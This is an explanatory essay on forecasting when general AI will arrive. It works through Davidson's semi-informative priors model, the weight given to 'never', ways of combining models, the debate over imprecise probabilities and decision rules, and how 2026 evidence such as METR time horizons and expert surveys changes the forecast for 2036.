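The probability of no success in the first *n* years shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, the probability of a million years without success is 0.03%. After 10,000 years of failure, a forecaster using this model would still be certain of eventual success, and would give even odds of it coming within another 10,299 years.

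Eventual success is certain in this model because the beta distribution spreads its weight over yearly chances between 0 and 1 and puts none on exactly 0. Any yearly chance above 0, however small, will bring success given enough years. The number of virtual successes affects only how long this takes.

Counting trials by research instead of years can push the forecast for AGI much later. Once a field stops growing, each 1% rise in its total research takes longer than the last. Davidson calculated that if the number of AI researchers grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed level, there would be about a 41% chance of AGI taking more than 1.2 million years. But the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived also falls to zero in the end.

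Philosophers discussed this problem long before it came up in AI forecasting. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the sun rising every day forever, and to any scientific law that covers infinitely many cases. Harold Jeffreys thought this was plainly wrong, because scientists do become confident of laws. He and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving a law some probability at the start, so that evidence could raise it.

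Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Davidson notes that Carnap's preferred method is mathematically equivalent to his own model with one virtual success. The method gave universal laws a probability of zero in an infinite world, but Carnap argued that people seldom need a law to hold everywhere. An engineer building a bridge needs the laws of mechanics to hold for that bridge, not for every object in the universe.

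For AGI, the law is "every attempt fails". Carnap's reply works fairly well for forecasting the next ten years, since the models give sensible probabilities for ten more failures. It doesn't help with whether AGI will ever arrive, so Davidson uses a remedy like Jeffreys's and assigns some of the initial probability to AGI never arriving.

"Never" here means that every trial would fail, however long people kept trying. It doesn't cover a future in which people give up or a government stops them, because then there are no more trials.

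### Updating the weight on "never"

In Davidson's 2021 example, "never" starts with a weight of 20%, and the other 80% goes to the usual model with a 1/300 start. The two make different predictions about the 64 years to 2020. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures are certain. Under the usual model, their chance is 299/363, or 82.4%. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on "never" is

0.20 × 1 ÷ (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.824) = 23%

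The usual model has the other 77% of the weight. On its own, it gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, so the combined forecast was 77% of that, or 3.2%.

With 70 failures and ten years to go, the same 20% starting weight gives these results:

| First-trial probability | Weight on "never" after 70 failures | AGI by the end of 2036, ignoring "never" | AGI by the end of 2036, including it | Davidson's 2021 figure, including it |
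|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 54% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 69% | 11.2% | 3.5% | 5.9% |

Past a certain point, more optimism in 1956 means a lower forecast today. The highest forecast available with these assumptions is about 5%, from a start near 1/34. Someone who started higher than that should have been so surprised by the failures that they now mostly believe AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule is the extreme case. In the online discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson put the weight on "never" at 92% by 2020 if Laplace's rule has the other 80% at the start. (The formula gives 94%.)

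With a 1/10 start, 64 failures raised the weight on "never" from 20% to 67%. Davidson finds that implausible and concludes that the 1/10 start must be wrong, because a few decades without success shouldn't move someone from thinking AGI is probably possible to thinking it probably isn't. He takes such large shifts as strong evidence against any start above 1/20 and weak evidence against any start above 1/100.

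The argument is sound, but the shift is so large partly because the forecaster considers only two options, that AGI is easy or that it is impossible. Suppose they instead gave 20% to "never", 40% to a 1/10 start and 40% to a 1/1000 start. After 70 failures, "never" would rise to only 32%. Most of the weight lost by the 1/10 start would go to the 1/1000 start, on which AGI is possible but very hard, and which would rise to 60%.

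Adding "never" may also count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 because a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years felt right may already have allowed for impossibility. To keep that 25% after setting aside 20% for "never", they would have to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/220. The forecast for 2036 would then be 2.5%, almost the same as without "never".

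### Could AGI be impossible?

The mathematician Roger Penrose made one of the best-known arguments that general AI is impossible in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, even though a program limited to those rules can't prove it. If he was right, human understanding is more than running a program, and no software could match it at every cognitive task.

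The usual reply is to point to the human brain, which *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* calls an existence proof of general intelligence. This doesn't refute Penrose, who agreed that the brain is physical but thought it used processes no computer can reproduce. Davidson allows in a footnote to his supplement that general intelligence might be impossible outside biology. Another objection to Penrose's argument is that Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians can't be certain that their own reasoning is. Most experts think AGI is feasible, and Davidson gave impossibility only a 10% chance in his central forecast for AGI and 20% in his lowest.

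Putting weight on "never" also addresses a common worry about the method, that it would give decent odds to almost anything people have long hoped for. Davidson's examples are the arrival of the Messiah and the discovery of the philosopher's stone. No serious scientific field is working towards either, so the first-trial probability should be much lower, the count of failures should start much earlier, and "never" should have far more weight. A forecaster who is 99% sure that something is impossible can't give it more than a 1% chance in the next decade, whatever the model's other inputs.

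### Combining several models

"Never" is just one more model, and a forecaster can combine as many as they like. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each model a starting weight, without using the record of failures.
2. Multiply each weight by the chance that the model gave to the record, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
3. Average the models' forecasts using the new weights.

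Davidson explains the second step with the example of a red button whose behavior God has set by flipping a coin. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average, 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, because silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails. The chance of a pop on the next press therefore falls from 40.5% to about 14%.

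Leaving the weights alone also leads to contradictions. In another of his examples, Alex gives 50% weight to a model in which each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and 50% to one in which the button is dead, and he never changes these weights. Taking the presses one at a time, he gives each a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But he also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button is dead, so the answer can't be above 50%. The correct figure is 44%. If Alex trusted both methods, a bookmaker could sell him a bet that pays £1 if any of the three presses makes a sound for 58p, buy it back for 44p, and make 14p whatever the button did.

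For AGI, updating the weights matters most when the models disagree widely. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to starting probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. If the weights stay equal, the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. Updating changes the weights to 7%, 36% and 57% and lowers the forecast to 3.3%. With only the two lower starting probabilities, updating lowers the forecast less, from 3.3% to 2.7%.

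Failure changes the forecast both by updating each model and by shifting the weights between models. Davidson checked whether the two effects together lower the forecast too much. He found that adding about 0.2 to the number of virtual successes would offset the extra effect of shifting the weights, a change too small to matter.

It is hard to keep the record of failure from influencing the starting weights. In the online discussion, a reader suggested that Davidson had counted the failures twice, because the only evidence that AGI is ambitious is that nobody built it in 65 years. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, in which case the range was too low.

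### The 8% forecast, then and now

Davidson's central estimate gave 30% each to models that count trials by calendar years, research and computing power, and 10% to "never". He made a low and a high estimate by choosing several pessimistic or optimistic inputs at once:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
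| Starting weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on "never" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2021 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by the end of 2036, after 70 failures | 0.8% | 4.3% | 11% |

The low estimate also uses half a virtual success, which makes failures count for more. The high estimate leaves out most of the failures before 2000 and assumes that somebody will spend $100 billion on a single training run by 2036. Davidson's 2021 forecast put the chance of general AI by the end of the century at 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

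The new central figure comes from six models:

| Model | Starting weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2026 | Weight now | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 81% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Research | 30% | 63% | 26% | 5.0% |
| Computing power, by comparison with research | 5% | 56% | 4% | 5.3% |
| Computing power, even odds at 10^24 operations | 10% | 46% | 6% | 6.4% |
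| Computing power, even odds at 10^41 operations | 15% | 77% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Never | 10% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

The average of the last column, using the current weights, is 4.3%. This assumes that the largest training run now uses 10^27 operations and that this will grow about 500-fold in ten years, the rate implied by Davidson's central assumptions. With 100-fold growth the average is 3.8%, and with 10,000-fold growth it is 5.2%. The same calculation applied to the record as of 2021 gives 7.4%, close to the 7.5% that Davidson rounded to 8%. He also calculated in advance that his central estimate would be 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

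Updating the weights makes little difference here. If they had stayed at their starting values, the new forecast would be 4.6% instead of 4.3%. The starting weights matter more, since the forecasts of the five models that allow AGI range from 2.6% to 9.4%. Davidson says he set those weights by intuition, so although averaging avoids relying on a single model, the result is no more objective than the weights.

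### Whether to give a single number

Epoch AI compared several published forecasts and rated Davidson's the best of those that rely mainly on past cases rather than on the details of AI technology. The academics who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy were more critical, but they mostly objected to the kind of answer Davidson gave, not to it being too high or too low.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed a version with a central estimate of 7.3%. They thought the decimal place was far too precise for such a vague question with such subjective inputs, and they wanted a wider range. They also raised the more radical possibility that the evidence might not justify any exact probability. A range of 1% to 18% can mean that any single number within it would be a reasonable opinion. On the more radical view, it would be a mistake to settle on a single number, and one's opinion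 should be the whole range.

Philosophers call such a state an imprecise probability. Radzvilas writes in *ambiguity coherence and performance* that it is usually represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For AGI, the set could contain each of the models above. After another year without success, the forecaster updates every model but doesn't average them.

Reporting the range of forecasts from a set of models is more honest about our ignorance than combining them into a mixture, but it makes learning harder. If the set includes a model in which AGI is never built, the bottom of the range is 0% and stays there until somebody builds AGI, however much progress comes first. In a mixture, that model can lose weight to models that predicted the progress better.

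Imprecise probabilities can also lead to odd choices, as the philosopher Adam Elga has argued. Suppose a forecaster's range for AGI by the end of 2036 is 0.8% to 11%, and somebody offers them two bets:

- The first wins £97 if AGI arrives by then and loses £3 if it doesn't. It is a good bet if the probability is above 3%.
- The second loses £95 if AGI arrives by then and wins £5 if it doesn't. It is a good bet if the probability is below 5%.

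A forecaster who accepts only bets that look good at every probability in their range will refuse both. Yet taking both bets guarantees a £2 gain, and anyone with a single probability would take at least one. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the fault lies in the overcautious betting rule, and that other rules avoid it.

### Expected value or least regret

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who also reviewed the work, thought the estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but he objected to reducing the forecast to one. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, so a single number doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. He preferred to keep a set of probability distributions, weight each one, update the weights on the evidence, and use the whole set to make decisions.

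Halpern's preferred decision rule minimises regret, meaning the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. The more familiar rule maximises expected value, the average result weighted by probability. Davidson's reply to the review shows how they can disagree, using a choice about whether to invest in research on AI safety. The pay-offs are invented:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
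|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose five models have equal weight. One predicts that AGI is near, and four predict that it is far away. The expected value of investing is 3/5 and the expected value of not investing is 1, so not investing is the better choice under the first rule.

To minimise regret, the forecaster compares the largest regret each action could bring. Investing when AGI is far away gives 0 instead of 1, a regret of 1. Not investing when AGI is near gives 1 instead of 3, a regret of 2. Investing has the smaller maximum regret, so this rule favours it.

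The regret rule protects against a serious possibility to which most models give little or no probability, but its result can depend on how the forecaster counts the models. If the forecaster merges the four pessimistic models into one with four times the weight, the model in which AGI is near has only a quarter of the merged model's weight. Halpern's rule multiplies each regret by the model's relative weight, so the regret of not investing falls from 2 to 0.5, while the regret of investing stays at 1. The rule now favors not investing, although nothing about AGI has changed.

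Expected value can also favour precautions against unlikely events if the stakes are high enough. With a 4.3% chance that AGI is near, investing has the higher expected value if its pay-off in that case is above about 23 instead of 3. So a forecaster who worries about being caught unprepared can account for that worry in the pay-offs and keep a single probability.

Davidson agreed that merging the models suits only people who maximise expected value. He had wanted to start with the simplest version, and comparing decision rules would have meant listing the possible actions and how well each would turn out for different arrival dates. Halpern also warned about factors nobody had thought of, and gave examples of events that could change the chance of success, such as the election of a government hostile to AI or an attack by one country on another that seemed close to AGI. Davidson accepted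 that the work had probably missed some factors, and said people should treat it as one perspective.

### Trusting the early years of a forecast

The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions instead of stating them at the start. His main objection was that the model is least reliable for estimating the chance of an early arrival, such as AGI by 2036, which is what Davidson mainly used it for. If the true probability is concentrated around some distant date, a curve that is highest at the start will give far too much probability to the early years, even if it gets the median date right. Hanson would therefore trust such a simple model more for the median.

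The effect can be large. In Davidson's model, a first-year chance of 1/300 puts the median at 299 years of work. Suppose another forecaster has almost the same median, 300 years, but uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 75 years. After 70 years of failure, this forecaster's chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 0.06%, compared with 2.6% in Davidson's model.

Davidson thinks a bell curve is unreasonable because it implies too much knowledge about the date. It also implies that the chance of success in the next year keeps rising, even after 500 years of failure. He argues that the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI looked at the start, how much the failures count and how fast research grows. If those stay the same, he expects any other reasonable curve to change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

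As with the models that split AGI into components, that defence depends on holding fixed the chance of AGI in the first 100 years. Hanson's objection is stronger for someone who is surer of the median than of that chance. The forecaster can't tell from the count of failures which of the two to hold fixed, because 70 failures were likely under both the bell curve and Davidson's curve.

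## Adding what is known about present AI systems

The 2.6% forecast for the end of 2036 rests on a count of failed years and a judgement, made as if in 1956, about how hard AGI would be, so it would be the same if the best AI of 2026 could barely play chess. Raising it to 50% would require evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Forecasters in 2026 disagree widely about whether present AI systems are evidence that strong.

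### What the count leaves out

Suppose a high jumper has tried 70 times to clear two metres and failed every time. Her record is 0 out of 70 whether her best jump is 1.20 metres or 1.98, and whether or not she has improved this year. Anyone betting on her next attempt would want to know her best height and whether she has been improving.

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems have achieved, how fast they are improving, what fraction of the work toward AGI is done and what AI researchers expect. He even left out the modest argument, which he gave as an example in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way from it.

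Knowing that researchers have finished some parts of the goal can raise the forecast less than one might expect. In the model with 100 independent components, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4.5%. Showing that 99 were finished would raise it only to 12.3%, because researchers would have worked on the last one for 70 years without finishing it. How long people have been able to work on the remaining parts matters more. In the version with ten components, finishing nine gives a forecast of 10.5%, but this rises to 33% if work on the tenth became possible only five years ago.

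### When to set the record aside

Some evidence is so good that the record hardly matters. In Davidson's example, nobody needs a base rate to forecast the next iPhone once Apple has announced the release date. A steady trend towards a known threshold is nearly as good. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so engineers could estimate when it would pass any given figure. Missing precursors can also rule out an early date. A large settlement on Mars would need years of visible preparation, and the absence of that preparation today makes a settlement next year almost impossible.

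AI capabilities show a measurable trend, but the level that would amount to general AI is unknown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. At that pace, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

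It is unclear what reaching a time horizon of 2,000 hours would mean. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, once used time horizons to predict when AI would fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a huge weakness of this method is that they don't know what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

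The trend also mainly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on these tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vague or slow to appear. METR has begun to test models on these harder-to-judge tasks too, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The strict definition of AGI requires a system to perform virtually every cognitive task, so the abilities that improve most slowly will determine the date.

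### The update in odds

Combining the record with other evidence is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by the end of 2036) ÷ (chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

The record-based forecast is 10/379, or odds of 10 to 369. Evidence that is 36.9 times as likely if AGI arrives in time makes the odds even. The required strength depends heavily on where the forecaster starts:

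| Forecast before the evidence | Evidence 3 times as likely | 10 times | 37 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (low estimate) | 2.4% | 7.5% | 23% | 45% |
| 2.6% (calendar years, 1/300 start) | 7.5% | 21% | 50% | 73% |
| 4.3% (central mixture of models) | 12% | 31% | 62% | 82% |
| 11% (high estimate) | 27% | 55% | 82% | 93% |

A factor of 37 means that AI like today's had at most a 2.7% chance of existing by now if AGI comes after 2036, because no evidence can have more than a 100% chance of appearing. That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because the model puts most arrivals after 2036 long after it. It gives a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2395, and in most histories with a wait that long, computers in 2026 would presumably not be proving famous theorems.

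It helps to split the late arrivals into two groups. The record-based probabilities below come from the model with a 1/300 start, but the chances in the third column are invented:

| AGI arrives | Probability from the record | Chance of AI like today's by 2026 | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 2.6% | 80% | 42% |
| 2037–2056 | 4.9% | 40% | 39% |
| After 2056 | 92.5% | 1% | 19% |

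Present AI systems raise the forecast for 2036 mainly by making very late dates implausible, but that alone can't bring it to 50%. Even if today's AI were impossible in every history where AGI comes after 2056, and equally likely in the other two groups, the forecast would be only 35%. A higher forecast requires evidence that distinguishes an arrival in 2033 from one in 2043, and for that the pace of progress matters more than how capable systems are now.

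The 1% is the most important of the invented numbers. Someone who thinks systems like today's could easily exist 30 or more years before AGI might use 5% instead, which would lower the forecast for 2036 from 42% to 24%.

### How strong the present evidence is

The best evidence of a fast pace comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI is speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

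Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgment of careful evaluators, which should count for less than seeing the data.

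Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. An extrapolation of METR's chart gave the best models of 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI found for its own internal research work and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes. (Anthropic has not released comparable data, and may be ahead of both.)

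A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, which would take about 25 months if performance on real work doubled as quickly as METR's measure. The gap alone is therefore a weak argument against AGI by 2036. Naam's stronger point is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months at one company is a short record, but if that slower growth continues, the evidence for an early date is much weaker than the benchmarks suggest.

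In 2021, Davidson thought the evidence from AI systems should lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI was not close to matching humans at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. But in November 2026 he reported a "strong update towards shorter timelines" (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*), because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all of that research, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

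A factor of ten seems easy to defend, because few of the histories in which AGI is a century away would contain AI systems that do research. A factor of 37 is plausible but depends on the pace, and the best data on that are either secret or cover only a few months. Multiplying the odds by these factors raises a starting probability of 2.6% to 21% and 50%, respectively.

### Counting the evidence once

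Fast growth in computing power is the easiest evidence to count twice. Using it to define trials raises the forecast from 2.6% to about 10%, which multiplies the odds by 4.1. A forecaster who starts from that 10% and multiplies the odds by 4.1 again because computing power is growing so fast gets 31%. Growth in the number of researchers can be counted twice in the same way. Davidson notes that a field's rapid growth is also a sign that earlier work went well, which his research-based models miss. A forecaster can raise the forecast somewhat for this evidence of past progress, but not for the growth itself.

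Present systems' failure to be AGI is also in the count already, as the seventieth failure. How far they fall short is new information.

Benchmarks overlap with each other too. Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, would multiply the odds that it is near by 32. But if longer time horizons, better exam scores and faster coding all come from one improvement in training, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Expert forecasts overlap with the benchmarks, because the experts have seen them.

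The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), shows how related measurements can interact. It estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate without it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The forecasters left the model unchanged but used only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than the first alone. Multiplying the odds once for each measurement would have moved the date earlier instead.

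### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

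People often quote 2050 without the condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are hard to compare directly, but each implies a factor by which the forecaster's other evidence has multiplied the record-based odds for the same date:

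| Source | Milestone | Forecast | From the record alone | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals, at up to five times the cost | About 20% by 2039 | 3.4% | 7 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.3% | 200–690 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Completes software tasks of a given length half the time | No date for AGI; length doubles every 3.6 months | – | – |

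The definitions can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because the milestone with the much earlier date is the harder one. Timing explains some of it, since the panel answered in April and May, before AI's run of mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's short-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. But a factor of 200 requires evidence that would hardly ever appear if AGI were even two or three years further off, and a trend of rapid improvement that people interpret so differently can't provide that.

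The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence can't establish when transformative AI will arrive, so people should plan for a broad range of dates rather than a single early or late one. Even forecasters known for early dates have broad distributions. Ord points to an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. That is about a 76% chance by the end of 2036. The world would be very different at the early and late ends of that range, and people should prepare differently for each, which a forecast of a single date leaves out. Slow projects can still be worthwhile, since a book with a one in five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value. Some people accept the broad range but still give priority to preparing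 for early dates, because an early arrival would be more dangerous and leave less time to prepare.

### Looking back at the 2021 forecast

Davidson's central forecast in 2021, an average over several models, was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He suggested that anyone who thought AI was still too far from AGI to reach it within five years could simply count those years as failures in advance, which lowered the forecast to 4.6%. The two figures imply that he gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2025.

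AGI didn't arrive in those five years, and Davidson had put the chance of that at about 96%. A sceptic who gave AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving would have put it at 99.9%, so the outcome favours the sceptic over Davidson by a factor of only 1.04. It favours Davidson over an optimist who gave AGI a 30% chance by a factor of 1.4. Neither comparison is much evidence about whether the method works. Testing it would take many forecasts of the same kind. If 100 technologies were each given a 3.6% chance and the forecasts were accurate, we would expect three or four to arrive. Davidson suggested such a test on the things people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, but left it for future research.

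The five years show how much evidence the method leaves out. Someone who used only this method would have roughly halved their forecast for 2036 while AI systems went from GPT-3 to doing original research, and would have made the same cut if AI had stopped improving in 2021. Davidson's views moved in the opposite direction once he added the other evidence.

### Revising after another year without AGI

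If 2027 passes without AGI, the record-based probability of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 2.6% to 2.4%, almost entirely because there is one less year for it to happen. The probability for the next ten years, which would then end in 2037, stays at 2.6%.

A year without success lowers a forecast more if the forecaster expected success soon. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of success by the end of 2036, spread evenly over the ten years from 2027. One failed year lowers this to 47%, and five lower it to 33%. If the forecaster had instead put half of that 50% on 2027, the first failed year would lower the forecast to 33%.

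Years without AGI also provide evidence about the pace of progress, which forecasters can use best if they wrote down their expectations beforehand. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's measurable predictions and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid rise to superintelligence that their scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

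A single measurement can mislead. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After a new model reached about 12 hours by early March, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. But the measurement's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The November tasks were harder, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

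Forecasts should move in both directions over time. *A visualization of changing agi timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Anyone who can already tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. The slow fall in the record-based forecast is consistent with this, because the 2.6% is a weighted average of two possibilities for the end of 2027. There is a 0.3% chance that AGI has arrived and the forecast is 100%, and a 99.7% chance that it hasn't and the forecast is 2.4%.
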